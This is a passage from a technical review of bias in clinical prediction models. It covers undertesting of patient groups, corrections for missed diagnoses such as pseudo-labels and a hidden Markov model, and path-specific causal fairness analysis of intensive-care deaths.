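Averaging over treatments requires more overlap than estimating untreated risk does, because the records must include outcomes for each kind of patient under every treatment in the policy. A bank can offer most loan terms to most applicants, but no doctor would put a healthy patient on a ventilator or withhold one from a patient who cannot breathe unaided. For medical use, the policy would have to exclude such combinations, so treatment would again depend on illness.

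## How can a model be corrected when some groups were tested less?

Unlike treatment, which changes what happens to patients, a diagnostic test mainly changes what is recorded about them. To correct for missed diagnoses, developers have to estimate how many of the untested patients were ill.

### When untested patients count as healthy

*Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) uses the term *disparate censorship* for a difference between groups in how often doctors test for a condition. Developers often label untested patients as negative. Many sepsis models do this automatically, because the definition of sepsis they use requires a test result. Training only on tested patients instead could produce a model that works only for the small share of patients who get tested.

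The causal graph that Chang and colleagues draw has five variables: group membership, the patient's recorded characteristics, whether a doctor ordered the test, whether the patient has the condition, and the label in the data. Arrows run from group membership and characteristics to testing, from characteristics to the condition, and from testing and the condition to the label. In some versions, group membership also affects the characteristics or the condition. If 1 means yes and 0 means no, and the test is always right, then:

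Label = tested × has the condition

The label can therefore be wrong only by marking a sick patient as healthy. In the kidney disease example from the first section, the labels are wrong for 20% of sick patients in one group and 50% in the other. If doctors use the model's low predictions to decide whom to test, they will keep missing the same patients.

Testing rates can differ for a good reason, such as one group needing more tests. Chang and colleagues use the word *undertesting* only when one group is tested less than another at the same risk. A sicker group is therefore undertested if it gets only as many tests as everyone else.

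Undertesting does not always make a model rank patients worse in one group than in another. Chang and colleagues compared the AUROC within each group. They also checked whether sick patients in one group outranked healthy patients in the other as often as the reverse. They found these conditions:

| How the groups differ | No gap in ranking | Possible gap in ranking |
|---|---|---|
| They do not differ in characteristics, or in risk for given characteristics | Even if doctors undertest one group | None expected |
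| One group has characteristics that put it at higher risk | Doctors undertest the lower-risk group, or miss no cases | Doctors undertest the higher-risk group and miss cases |
| The same characteristics mean different risks in each group | The model includes group membership, and doctors weigh characteristics in proportion to their effect on risk in each group | Doctors look for signs that matter less in one group |

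When the groups do not differ, a model cannot tell them apart, so it makes the same errors in both. The second row is less obvious. Suppose that group B has more patients with severe symptoms, and that the model does not include group membership. Doctors test everyone in one group but only a quarter of the other:

| Patients | True share with the disease | Share who belong to group B | Recorded share if doctors undertest B | Recorded share if doctors undertest A |
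|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate symptoms | 40% | 20% | 34% | 16% |
| Severe symptoms | 60% | 80% | 24% | 51% |

If doctors undertest group B, severe symptoms appear safer than moderate ones because most patients with severe symptoms go untested. If doctors undertest group A, the recorded rates are still too low, but they are correctly higher for severe symptoms than for moderate ones.

The third row could apply to heart attacks, which may cause different symptoms in women and men. If doctors order tests mainly for the symptoms typical of men, a model will learn too little about the symptoms that matter in women.

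Chang and colleagues confirmed the pattern in simulations where everyone with a risk score of at least 5 had the disease. They had doctors test one group at scores of 5 or above, and raised the other group's testing threshold from 5 to 7. When the less-tested group had the higher risk, the gaps in ranking grew with the threshold. When it had the lower risk, the groups' AUROCs differed by at most 0.01, even when doctors missed nearly all of its cases. In further simulations, the gaps widened as the causes of disease in the two groups became more different.

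These results should not reassure an auditor who finds equal AUROCs. Suppose doctors test only one in ten of the patients in a group who have a disease, and the untested patients are recorded as not having it. A model that includes group membership could predict a 10% risk for every patient in the group with the disease and 0% for everyone else in it. It would rank the group's patients perfectly, but a hospital that followed up only patients above 20% would miss every case in the group.

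Disparate censorship occurs in real records. Chang and colleagues compared 337,630 admissions of White patients with 80,293 admissions of Black patients in MIMIC-IV. Black patients had lower rates of several common tests, including blood counts, blood cultures and chest X-rays. Unlike the comparisons described earlier, this one does not adjust for severity of illness, so it does not establish undertesting.

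### Learning from the patients who were tested

Developers can treat a test much as they treat the absence of treatment in the previous section. If the records contain everything that influenced both testing and disease, tested patients show how common the disease is among untested patients with the same characteristics:

P(has the condition given x) = P(positive label given x, tested)

Developers can fit a model to tested patients only, or weight those patients to resemble all patients. A common weakness is poor overlap between tested and untested patients, because doctors may rarely test patients who seem well.

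Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, propose a method that uses the untested patients as well:

1. Fit one model of the disease to tested patients, and another of each patient's probability of being tested.
2. Give each untested patient a provisional label equal to the predicted risk. Tested patients keep their results.
3. Refit the disease model to everyone, with a penalty that depends on the probability of testing.
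4. Repeat the second and third steps until the predictions settle.

The refitting step minimises this quantity, added up over all patients:

L(q, p) + q × L(label, p × t)

Here L is a standard measure of prediction error, q is the provisional label or test result, p is the new prediction and t is the probability of testing. The product p × t is the predicted chance that the record shows the disease. Untested patients have a label of 0, so the penalty lowers their predictions, especially when doctors were likely to test them. If the provisional risk is 40%, the best new prediction is about 39% for a patient who had a 10% chance of a test, and about 30% for one who had a 90% chance. This counteracts ordinary models' tendency to exaggerate the risk of often-tested patients relative to others. But it can also make a correct risk estimate too low, and Chang and Wiens evaluated the method by how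 well it ranked patients, which would not reveal that error.

In one set of simulations, doctors tested a quarter of patients, and the group with half the disease rate was twice as likely to get a test. The median AUROC was 0.66 for an ordinary model, 0.79 for the new method and 0.82 for a model fitted to tested patients only. But the new method was more reliable across different versions of the disease, with a lowest AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.62 for the model fitted to tested patients. It also ranked the two groups slightly more evenly than the other methods.

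Chang and Wiens then used records of 5,301 patients from MIMIC-III to predict sepsis. About 90% of these patients had a blood culture, so the researchers treated the recorded diagnoses as true and hid some of them by simulating biased testing. Their method had a median AUROC of 0.62, close to the 0.63 of a model trained on all the diagnoses. Three of the other methods had smaller gaps between Black and White patients, although one of these ranked patients worse than chance. In the simulated data, the method was worth using at moderate levels of testing. Every method left large gaps between groups when there was very little testing, and fitting a model to tested patients was enough when there was a lot.

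### When the predictors are missing too

When doctors miss a diagnosis, a prediction model can't later use it as a risk factor. Zink, Luan and Chen (2024) studied this problem in *Access to care improves EHR reliability and clinical risk prediction model performance*, using data from 134,513 participants in All of Us, a US research programme that links surveys to health records. In the previous year, 42.9% of participants had trouble affording care and 34.6% delayed it, and many were in both groups.

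The researchers checked how often health records lacked a condition that participants said they had. For 29 of 37 conditions, this happened more often among people with cost-constrained or delayed care (poor access). Among participants who reported high blood pressure, the diagnosis was missing for 47% of those with poor access and 41% of those with standard care. For depression, the figures were 64% and 60%. People with poor access had an average of 2.0 missing diagnoses, compared with 1.7 for others, but they also reported more illness, so more diagnoses could be missing. After the researchers adjusted for the type of condition, poor access lowered the chance of a recorded diagnosis by only about one percentage point, or two when they used only the previous year's records. Some self-reports may also have been wrong.

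Zink and colleagues next predicted new diagnoses of type 2 diabetes within two years among 52,046 participants. Sensitivity, the share of new cases the model flagged, was 66.4% for people with standard care, 58.2% for those with cost-constrained care and 57.0% for those with delayed care. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and the share of healthy people left unflagged, differed by up to 3.6 percentage points between groups. The AUROC did not differ significantly.

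Adding self-reported conditions to the model raised sensitivity by 11.2 percentage points among people with cost-constrained care, to 69.4%, and removed most of the gap between the groups. Adding only whether a person had standard access to care made little difference. This is encouraging evidence that asking patients about their health can work as an inexpensive correction.

The size of the gap is much less certain than the published confidence intervals imply. Only 0.6% of participants received a new diagnosis, roughly 140 with standard care and 130 with delayed care. With so few cases, a 95% confidence interval for the 9.4-point gap would run from about −2 to 21 points. The published intervals extend less than one point either side of each sensitivity, the width that results from counting every participant instead of only the new cases.

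Age may also explain part of the gap. Participants with delayed care were 45 years old on average, while those with standard care were 58. Younger people usually have lower predicted risks, so a single cut-off will flag fewer of the younger people who do develop diabetes. The study also used recorded diagnoses as the outcome, so it counted a low prediction as correct when a person had diabetes that no doctor had found. Self-reported conditions improve the predictors but don't correct this error.

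### Late arrival, faster progression and fewer visits

Patients in a group that doctors see less often may also differ in how their disease develops. Chiang, Shanmugam and Beecy (2024) built a disease-progression model, which estimates how a patient's hidden severity changes over time, to separate three disparities. Patients in one group may be sicker when they first receive care, may get worse faster afterwards, or may have fewer visits than equally ill patients in other groups.

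Each disparity appears in a different part of the data. Measurements at the first visit show how far the disease had advanced, and changes between visits show how fast it progresses. The number of visits by patients of similar severity shows whether one group gets less follow-up. A model can separate these disparities only if a given measurement indicates the same severity in every group.

Ignoring any of the three can bias the estimates. For example, on a severity scale from 0 to 10, most patients at 4 might visit twice a year and most patients at 6 three times. If one group visits only twice a year at severity 6, a model that treats visits as a sign of illness will pull its estimates for that group down towards 4. A model that assumes every group enters care at the same severity will underestimate the illness of patients who arrive late.

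Chiang and colleagues applied their model to 2,942 patients with heart failure and found groups that faced each kind of disparity. Accounting for the disparities changed which patients the model identified as high-risk. It is harder to show that the new ranking is more accurate, because nobody observes a patient's true severity directly.

### Modelling disease and testing together

Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models*, use a similar idea to correct a risk prediction. They reason that if doctors often discover a disease late in one group, that group probably had too few tests earlier.

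Suppose that in each period doctors test 10% of early-stage patients in one group and 5% in the other. Over ten periods in the early stage, 65% of the first group (1 − 0.9¹⁰) and 40% of the second (1 − 0.95¹⁰) would have at least one test. In reality, some patients would get worse. The table also shows what happens if 10% of early-stage patients progress in each period, and doctors test 30% of late-stage patients per period in both groups:

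| Patients who start in the early stage | 10% tested per period | 5% tested per period |
|---|---|---|
| Tested within ten periods if nobody progresses | 65% | 40% |
| Diagnosed within ten periods if some progress | 80% | 68% |
| Share of those diagnoses made at the late stage | 42% | 60% |

Nobody knows how many people were ill (second row), but the records include the stage at diagnosis (third row), which helps to estimate how many early cases doctors missed.

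The method uses a *hidden Markov model*, which describes a process that nobody sees directly and whose next state depends only on its present one. Here the hidden state is the stage of disease. A transition matrix gives the probability of moving from one stage to another between periods:

| Stage now | No disease next | Early stage next | Late stage next |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disease | 1 − h | h | 0 |
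| Early | 0 | 1 − g | g |
| Late | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The probability of developing the disease, h, can depend on the patient's characteristics, group membership and time. The probability of progressing, g, is the same for everyone, and nobody recovers.

A testing matrix gives the probability of each possible entry in the records. These are the values that Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues used in their simulations, with those for the less-tested group in brackets:

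| Hidden stage | Negative test | Early disease found | Late disease found | No test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disease | 2.5% (1%) | 0 | 0 | 97.5% (99%) |
| Early | 0 | 10% (5%) | 0 | 90% (95%) |
| Late | 0 | 0 | 30% (30%) | 70% (70%) |

The zeros mean that test results are never wrong. The last row is based on the assumption that advanced disease causes signs obvious enough to prompt a test, regardless of the patient's group.

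To fit the model, the researchers look for the probabilities that make the observed test records most likely:

P(test record) = Σ P(stage history) × P(test record given stage history)

The sum includes every possible history. For example, if a patient wasn't tested in the first period and was diagnosed with late-stage disease in the second, the disease was either already late-stage in the first period or early-stage and then progressed. A negative test rules out disease up to that point.

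The researchers then change only the testing matrix, giving each person the testing rates of a well-tested reference group. Group membership can still affect the chance of developing the disease. If women do have more kidney disease, for example, their predicted risk stays higher. The estimand is a form of equal-care risk in which the care is testing. It is the probability of a diagnosis, not of disease, so it leaves out cases that doctors would miss even at the reference group's testing rates.

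Finally, the researchers replace some of the recorded outcomes. Suppose the less-tested group has 1,000 people, of whom 60 have a diagnosis, and the fitted model estimates that 80 would have one at the reference group's testing rates. The 60 keep their diagnoses, assuming that more testing would not have prevented any. The researchers scale the other 940 people's probabilities of diagnosis to add up to about 20, then use them to randomly draw a new outcome for each person. They then train an ordinary logistic regression on the new outcomes. Changing fewer outcomes than if they redrew everyone's limits the damage if the hidden Markov model is wrong.

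### Four simulated tests

Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues simulated 50,000 patients over ten periods, with a fifth of them in the less-tested group, and repeated each scenario 200 times. They tested the predictions on new patients whom doctors tested at the reference group's rates. These are the observed-to-expected ratios for the less-tested group:

| Scenario | Ordinary model | Model without group membership | Corrected model |
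|---|---|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | 1.34 | 1.30 | 1.01 |
| Tests miss 10% of early and 5% of late cases | 1.33 | 1.30 | 1.20 |
| Disease progresses faster in the less-tested group | 1.28 | 1.30 | 0.90 |
| Unequal testing began before the study | 1.25 | 1.32 | 1.01 |

Leaving out group membership hardly helped, and in two scenarios it made the underprediction worse. The correction raised predictions and brought the ratio closer to 1 in every scenario. It did not improve the ranking of patients within the group, and the AUROC stayed at about 0.7 for all the models.

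In the second scenario, an apparently minor error distorted the hidden Markov model's estimate of the progression rate. The true rate was 10% per period, but the average estimate was 65%. This is probably because some sick patients tested negative and were diagnosed with late-stage disease soon afterwards. A model that treats every negative test as correct can fit this pattern only by estimating very fast progression.

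The third scenario is the problem Chiang and colleagues set out to solve. Disease progressed in 13% of early-stage patients per period in the less-tested group and 10% in the other. Faster progression leads to more late-stage diagnoses. The method treated these extra diagnoses as a result of less testing, so it corrected too much. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues considered allowing each group its own rate of progression, but warned that the records may not contain enough information to distinguish faster progression from delayed diagnosis.

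### Kidney disease in UK Biobank

The researchers applied the method to 123,460 participants in UK Biobank, a large health study of volunteers. None had a diagnosis of chronic kidney disease at the start, and 3,524 received one within five years. The researchers classed stages 1 and 2 as early and stages 3 to 5 as late, and divided the five years into six-month periods. They counted a normal urine albumin test as a negative result.

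The fitted model estimated that doctors tested an average of 2.5% of people with early or no disease and 58% of people with late disease in each period. It also estimated that early disease took an average of four years to progress, and that 58% of people who had the disease had been diagnosed by the end.

Diabetes affected testing far more than sex, ethnicity or deprivation did. The odds ratios below compare people with each characteristic to otherwise similar people without it. The last column applies the fitted coefficients to a 57-year-old with early or no disease. The baseline is a White man who lives outside the most deprived fifth of areas and has none of the three conditions.

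| Patient | Odds ratio for testing | Chance of a test in six months |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 1.4% |
| Female | 0.69 | 1.0% |
| Most deprived fifth | 1.11 | 1.6% |
| Non-White | 1.49 | 2.1% |
| With diabetes | 10.36 | 13% |
| With diabetes, high blood pressure and cardiovascular disease | Not applicable | 33% |

Women were the only disadvantaged group that was tested less. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues suggest that non-White and more deprived people may have had more tests because of illnesses that the model left out. The correction therefore deals mainly with a medically justified difference in testing. Doctors are right to test people with diabetes more often, because diabetes damages the kidneys, but a model trained on the results will still exaggerate how much higher their risk is. The correction reduced the weight of diabetes in the logistic regression from 0.68 to 0.39.

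The paper defines the reference group in two conflicting ways. In the text, the intervention gives everyone the testing rate of White men outside the most deprived fifth who have diabetes, high blood pressure and cardiovascular disease. But the equation for the intervention sets the terms for all three conditions to zero, which describes men without them. The equation is probably a misprint, because only the definition in the text fits the results. Using men without these conditions as the reference would reduce testing for people with diabetes and leave it unchanged for many others, so it could not produce the large rise in predicted risk that the paper reports.

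With the reference group described in the text, a 57-year-old man would have a 33% chance of a test every six months, whether or not he had any of the conditions. This is close to screening the whole population. Some of the extra diagnoses would be mild disease that might never cause harm, so a higher predicted risk of diagnosis does not show that a person would benefit from being diagnosed.

The observed-to-expected ratio fell from 1.55 for the ordinary model to 1.01 for the corrected one among people without diabetes, and from 1.13 to 1.01 among people with diabetes. A model that left out sex, ethnicity and deprivation did worse than the ordinary model for women (1.66 compared with 1.52) and for non-White people (1.61 compared with 1.30). The AUROC was 0.73 with or without the correction.

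The "observed" outcomes behind the figure of 1.01 included diagnoses that the hidden Markov model had imputed, so the figure is not independent confirmation. The ordinary model's overall ratio of 1.51 implies about 5,300 diagnoses in the test data, of which only 3,524 were real. The researchers trained the corrected model to predict these partly imputed outcomes and then tested it on them, so a ratio close to 1 was almost guaranteed. They used repeated resampling to correct for overfitting, but this cannot reveal a false assumption about testing or progression. In the third simulation, the corrected model's true ratio was 0.90, but a test against its own imputed outcomes would have given a figure close to 1.

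### Checking against blood taken from everyone

UK Biobank also offers better evidence, because it took blood from participants at enrolment whether or not a doctor thought they needed a test. In *The Label Is Not the Disease*, Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026) compared the blood results with the health records of 186,449 participants. They also trained models to choose which people without a diagnosis to test. The last column compares models trained on recorded diagnoses with models trained on the blood results, when each selected the 10% of people at highest predicted risk.

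| Blood result at enrolment | No record of the condition | Of those, recorded within five years | Cases missed by training on records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes range | 19% | 81% | 26% fewer found |
| Kidney disease range | 32% | 55% | 23% fewer found |
| Anaemia range | 62% | 31% | 29% fewer found |

The kidney results cast doubt on the hidden Markov model's account of late-stage disease. A 58% chance of being tested in each six-month period implies that about 83% of late-stage patients would be diagnosed within a year. Jeong and colleagues found that, among people who had no recorded diagnosis at enrolment but whose results were in the kidney disease range, only 19% were diagnosed within a year. The two figures are not fully comparable, because one blood sample cannot establish chronic disease and people still without a record at enrolment may be those whom doctors tend to miss. But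 the difference is large, and suggests that advanced kidney disease can go unrecorded for years.

More testing alone would not solve this. Among people whose later tests by general practitioners showed poor kidney function, only 37% had a recorded diagnosis or relevant treatment within a year of the first abnormal result. The hidden Markov model, however, assumes that a positive test always leads to a diagnosis.

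Developers also cannot assume that disadvantaged groups always have more missing diagnoses. Doctors recorded anaemia within five years 11 percentage points more often in the most deprived fifth of participants than in the least deprived fifth, and 14 points more often in non-White than in White participants. Severity did not explain these differences.

Training on the blood results changed who would benefit from testing. For diabetes, the share of unrecorded cases that the model found among non-White participants rose from 32% to 89%, with no change for White participants. But the model selected 74% of non-White participants without a diagnosis, compared with 26% when trained on records. Only about 3% of those selected had a result in the diabetes range. Some of the gain may be an artefact, because the blood marker can be higher in South Asian and Black people than in White people with the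 same blood sugar.

Jeong and colleagues also found that later diagnoses are a poor test of a model for anaemia. They trained models on four kinds of label, and the model that best predicted later diagnoses was the worst at identifying people who already had low haemoglobin, because it had learned to predict whom doctors would diagnose.

Measuring a random sample of people may be more useful than a complicated correction. When the researchers trained a model directly on blood results from only 10% of the training participants, it did as well as a statistical correction of the recorded diagnoses for diabetes and kidney disease, and better for anaemia. A random sample also removes the need to guess why doctors tested some people and not others. But the sample has to include the groups that receive the least care, and UK Biobank's volunteers are healthier and less deprived than the general population.

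## How can unfair causal routes be separated from legitimate ones?

One group of patients may die more often in hospital than another because its members are older, arrive sicker and receive less treatment. A model that corrects for the unequal treatment should still account for age. Path-specific methods divide the difference in risk between groups into parts that follow different routes through a causal graph, so that developers can remove some parts and keep others.

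Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, define discrimination as an effect of a characteristic such as race or sex along routes that people consider unacceptable. Data alone cannot show which routes those are. For example, sex may affect hiring through an employer's fitness test, a route that may be acceptable for construction work but not for accountancy.

### The Standard Fairness Model

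Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, sort all variables into four sets. They call the resulting graph the Standard Fairness Model.

| Set | Meaning | Medical example |
|---|---|---|
| Group membership | The characteristic of interest, with two values | Race |
| Confounders | Variables that group membership does not cause but may be associated with | Age |
| Mediators | Variables that group membership may affect | Level of care |
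| Outcome | The event of interest | Death in hospital |

Arrows run from group membership and the confounders to the mediators, and from all three to the outcome. A two-headed arrow between group membership and the confounders means they may share a cause. "Confounder" has a looser meaning here than before, since age does not affect a person's race.

The model is practical for records with hundreds of variables because developers don't have to work out how the variables within a set affect each other. But they must assume that, apart from whatever links group membership to the confounders, no unrecorded variable affects more than one set. Unrecorded frailty would violate this assumption if it affected both the care patients get and their risk of death.

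Plečko and Bareinboim show that a simple comparison of groups cannot establish whether a gap comes from direct discrimination. Suppose a university admits 59% of men and 45% of women. One possible explanation is that it accepts 80% of applicants to science departments and 10% of applicants to the humanities, regardless of sex, but 70% of men and 50% of women apply to science. Another is that it ignores the department and favours men by 14 percentage points. Both explanations produce the same gap, but only the second involves direct discrimination.

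### Splitting a difference into three parts

The split relies on hypothetical averages that mix features of the two groups. Let R(i, j, k) be the average outcome if people had the confounders of group k, the mediators they would have as members of group j, and the direct effect of belonging to group i. If the Standard Fairness Model holds, developers can calculate it from the records:

R(i, j, k) = Σ P(outcome given group i, z, w) × P(w given group j, z) × P(z given group k)

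Here z stands for the confounders and w for the mediators, and the sum runs over all their values. In the counterfactual notation below, X is group membership, Y₁ is the outcome a person would have as a member of group 1, and Y₁,W₀ is the outcome they would have as a member of group 1 but with the mediators of group 0.

| Part of the difference | In terms of R | Counterfactual formula |
|---|---|---|
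| Direct effect | R(1, 0, 0) − R(0, 0, 0) | E[Y₁,W₀ − Y₀ given X = 0] |
| Indirect effect | R(1, 1, 0) − R(1, 0, 0) | E[Y₁ − Y₁,W₀ given X = 0] |
| Spurious effect | R(1, 1, 1) − R(1, 1, 0) | E[Y₁ given X = 1] − E[Y₁ given X = 0] |
| Total difference | R(1, 1, 1) − R(0, 0, 0) | E[Y given X = 1] − E[Y given X = 0] |

The parts add up to the total because the middle terms cancel. A positive value means the route raises the outcome in group 1 relative to group 0. Many papers define the indirect and spurious effects in the opposite direction, from group 1 to group 0, and so write the total as direct minus indirect minus spurious. This reverses the signs of those two effects but doesn't change their sizes.

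### One gap, three answers

In the hypothetical hospital, 24% of severe patients in group B die, compared with 11.2% in group A. With A as group 0 and B as group 1, the total difference is 12.8 percentage points. How it splits depends on what the developers do with level of care:

| Level of care | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Spurious effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded and classed as a mediator | 0 | 12.8 | 0 |
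| Unrecorded | 12.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Recorded but classed as a confounder | 0 | 0 | 12.8 |

If care is recorded and treated as a mediator, developers can calculate what share of patients in group B would die with group A's care. This equal-care risk is 11.2%, the same as in group A, so the direct effect is zero. If care is unrecorded, the only remaining route from group membership to death is the direct one. If developers class care as a confounder, the calculation treats it as a background difference, like age.

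The third classification is wrong in this hospital because group membership affects care. If developers make this mistake and remove direct and indirect effects but keep spurious ones, the model will retain the whole gap. The second row shows that a direct effect is whatever the recorded variables do not explain. It may include discrimination, biology or an unrecorded mediator (see the next section).

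Even with the right graph, there can be more than one correct way to divide a difference in death rates between care and the direct effect. Suppose treatment works less well in group B, so that 20% of treated severe patients die instead of 8%. The death rate is then 30% in group B and 11.2% in group A, a difference of 18.8 points. Giving group B the care of group A would lower its death rate to 22%, so care accounts for 8 points and the direct effect for 10.8. But giving group A the care of group B would raise its death rate to 24%, so care accounts for 12.8 points and the direct effect for only 6. Developers need to specify which change they mean.

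The same example shows how to improve on entering "A" for everyone, which would predict an 11.2% risk for severe patients in group B. A path-specific prediction changes only the care:

Equal-care risk = Σ P(death given illness, group, care) × P(care given illness, group A)

For group B, this gives 22%. It removes the effect of unequal care but keeps the real difference in how well treatment works. However, it requires records of the care patients received.

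### Choosing which routes to keep

Under the principle of business necessity, US employment law allows some practices that disadvantage a group if the employer needs them to run the business. Plečko and Bareinboim use this principle to decide which routes a model may keep. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) explains that forbidding every route should bring the model close to statistical parity, where average predictions are the same in each group. Forbidding only the direct route should bring it closer to predictive parity, where the same prediction means the same outcome rate in each group.

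Unfair and legitimate routes are rarely easy to separate in medicine. A patient may arrive with severe kidney disease because earlier doctors failed to test for it. That route is unjust, but a model that blocked it would underestimate how sick the patient is, which could again deprive them of treatment. A route should therefore stay in the model if it carries information about what the patient needs now, even if unfair care caused the difference in need.

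A cut-off can also enlarge a difference that developers have decided to allow. If the hospital flags everyone with a predicted risk above 20%, it flags all severe patients in group B and none in group A, so a gap of 12.8 points becomes a gap of 100. *Mind the Gap* (2024) analyses the risk score separately from the changes that occur when a cut-off turns the score into a decision.

### Penalising an effect during training

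Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, add a penalty to the quantity that a neural network minimises during training:

Average prediction error + λ × Σ (effect in the predictions − target effect)²

The sum covers the direct, indirect and spurious effects. The target is zero for a forbidden route and the effect in the data for a permitted one. Using the effect in the data stops the network from exaggerating a permitted difference while it removes a forbidden one.

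The weight λ determines how strictly the network has to meet these targets. To choose it, Plečko and Bareinboim train a network and test it on held-out data. If any effect differs significantly from its target, they try a larger weight, and otherwise a smaller one. This avoids an unnecessarily strong penalty. With few patients, though, a large unfair effect may not be statistically significant, so the search can produce a weight that is too small.

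The penalty also applies to average effects, which can hide differences that cancel out. Suppose the hypothetical hospital has equal numbers of mild and severe patients in each group, and its model predicts death on arrival, before anyone knows what care a patient will get. Group membership then affects the predictions directly, by an average of 6.4 points. A strict penalty on that average, with squared error as the measure of accuracy, would change the predictions as follows:

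| Patients | Group A, before | Group B, before | Group A, after | Group B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 11.2% | 24.0% | 14.4% | 20.8% |
| Mild | 13.8% | 13.8% | 17.0% | 10.6% |
| Average | 12.5% | 18.9% | 15.7% | 15.7% |

The average effect is now zero, but half of the gap between the groups remains among severe patients, and mild patients have a new gap in the opposite direction. Applying the penalty separately at each level of illness would prevent this, but every severe patient would then get the same 17.6% prediction as in the model that ignores group membership, which is too low for deciding treatment.

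Plečko and Bareinboim found that removing any of the three effects increased prediction error on US census data about salaries, and removing the indirect effect increased it most. They conclude that fairness and accuracy almost always conflict. But they measured accuracy against recorded outcomes, so where those outcomes reflect unequal care, the extra error does not necessarily mean the predictions are worse.

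*Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (Nabi and Benkeser, 2024) instead derives formulas for adjusting an unconstrained model's predictions so that a chosen effect meets its limit with the smallest possible increase in error.

### Sampling from a fairer world

Developers can change the distribution of the data behind a model instead of penalising the model itself. Nabi and Shpitser look for a "fair world", the distribution that best fits the real data among those with no effect along the forbidden routes. *Learning Optimal Fair Policies* (Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2018) extends the idea from predictions to decisions, such as whether a child welfare hotline should send a caseworker.

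Kashyap, Matijevic and colleagues (2026) adapt this method to health records in *A pipeline for enabling path-specific causal fairness in observational health data*. They estimate the forbidden effect by inverse-probability weighting, then adjust the distributions of group membership and the mediators to make the effect as small as possible. Finally, they average the model's predictions over the adjusted distributions.

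Even with a fair training set, new patients come from the real world, where their group has already affected their mediators. *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (2019) calls this a key difficulty with using a fair-world model for new cases. Averaging removes the influence of those mediators but also discards information about the patient. Losing that information hardly matters when the mediator is care that has not happened yet, but it could matter a great deal when the mediator is a measurement of illness.

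The closest fair world may not be the one developers want. Suppose they apply the method to equal numbers of severe patients in groups A and B, and let it change only who gets treatment. In the closest fair world, severe patients in both groups have a 70% chance of treatment and a 17.6% risk of death. Developers who want to predict the risk under group A's better care have to choose that care as the reference themselves.

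They also have to restrict what the method can change. The effect through care would disappear if treatment were equal, but also if treatment saved nobody, and the second assumption fits these patients' records better. If the method could change death rates as well as treatment rates, it might remove the effect by modeling treatment as useless.

Kashyap and colleagues applied both penalties and resampling to models for four diseases, and neither method was best in every case. They class the number of health visits a year as a confounder because it can be a proxy for unrecorded social conditions, such as access to care. But race or sex can also affect how often someone gets to see a doctor, which would make visits partly a mediator. A penalty on the indirect effect would then miss the part of the inequality caused by differences in visits.

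Direct and indirect effects are also hard to estimate when there are many mediators. In synthetic data with 500 or more mediators, Kashyap and colleagues found large errors in both, even with doubly robust methods. Keeping only the mediators that best predicted the outcome reduced the errors most.

### Deaths in intensive care in Australia and the United States

*An Algorithmic Approach for Causal Health Equity* uses the Standard Fairness Model to explain differences in hospital deaths after admission to intensive care. The Australian data covered 1,035,890 patients at 181 hospitals, including 38,736 Indigenous patients. The US data, from MIMIC-IV, covered 38,844 Black and White patients, of whom 4,640 were Black.

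The researchers classed age and sex as confounders and, in Australia, neighbourhood deprivation as well. They classed diagnosis, severity of illness, chronic illness and whether the admission was planned as mediators. The table shows the majority group's death rate minus the minority group's, so a positive number means a route made deaths more common in the majority group.

| Percentage points | Australia | United States |
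|---|---|---|
| Spurious effect | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Indirect effect | −2.7 | −1.3 |
| Direct effect | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Total difference | −0.4 | 0.8 |

Each of the three effects has the same sign in both countries, although the total differences suggest opposite problems. Minority patients died more often in Australia but less often in the US sample.

The spurious effect mainly reflects age. Indigenous patients were on average 13.6 years younger than other Australian patients, and Black patients were 6.3 years younger than White patients in the US. The indirect effect is in the opposite direction because minority patients had worse chronic health and more unplanned admissions. They were also more likely to be admitted for a medical condition rather than for surgery, and medical admissions carry a higher risk of death.

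The direct effect is more surprising, because minority patients were more likely to survive than majority patients with the same recorded characteristics, mainly among those admitted for medical reasons. The researchers doubt that biology explains this, because the two minority populations have very different ancestry and the advantage did not extend to surgical patients.

One suggested explanation for minority patients' lower death rate after admission to intensive care is poor access to primary care. If majority patients get early treatment for a condition, only their most severe cases reach intensive care. Minority patients may also be admitted with milder cases that a general practitioner could have prevented, and these additional admissions would lower their death rate.

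Several findings fit this explanation. After adjustment for age, Indigenous Australians were 182% more likely than others to enter intensive care for a medical reason and 79% more likely to do so for emergency surgery, but 14% less likely for planned surgery. In both countries, minority patients who survived were also more likely to return to intensive care.

The researchers divided the Australian patients into 12 combinations of age and type of admission. The survival advantage was larger where Indigenous people had a greater excess of admissions (correlation 0.45, confidence interval 0.22 to 0.68). That interval accounts for uncertainty about the value for each combination, but not for the small number of combinations. An ordinary confidence interval for the same correlation among 12 points runs from about −0.17 to 0.81. The researchers acknowledge that higher rates of disease could also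 explain the extra admissions.

If the primary care explanation is right, the "direct effect" is collider bias rather than an effect of group membership on survival, because the study included only people admitted to intensive care, and both illness and group membership affect admission. The same apparent advantage would also appear if SOFA, the severity score used in the US analysis, overstates how ill Black patients are, as the results of Sarkar and colleagues suggest it may.

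The researchers conclude that the disparities arise before patients reach intensive care, but their data cannot establish this because the mediators do not include treatment in intensive care. The effect of any difference in that treatment is counted in the direct effect, where other influences could hide it. *Causal Fairness for Survival Analysis* (Plečko, 2026) extends the method to survival at each point after admission. This can show when a gap develops, but it still cannot separate the effect of a mediator that is missing from the data.

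Whether a prediction model should keep the direct effect depends on what explains it. If minority patients are less ill than their records suggest, removing the effect would make the model overestimate their risk. If they survive more often because they receive more treatment, keeping it would make the model underestimate their risk without that treatment, as happened with the asthma patients.

### Oxygen readings and ventilation

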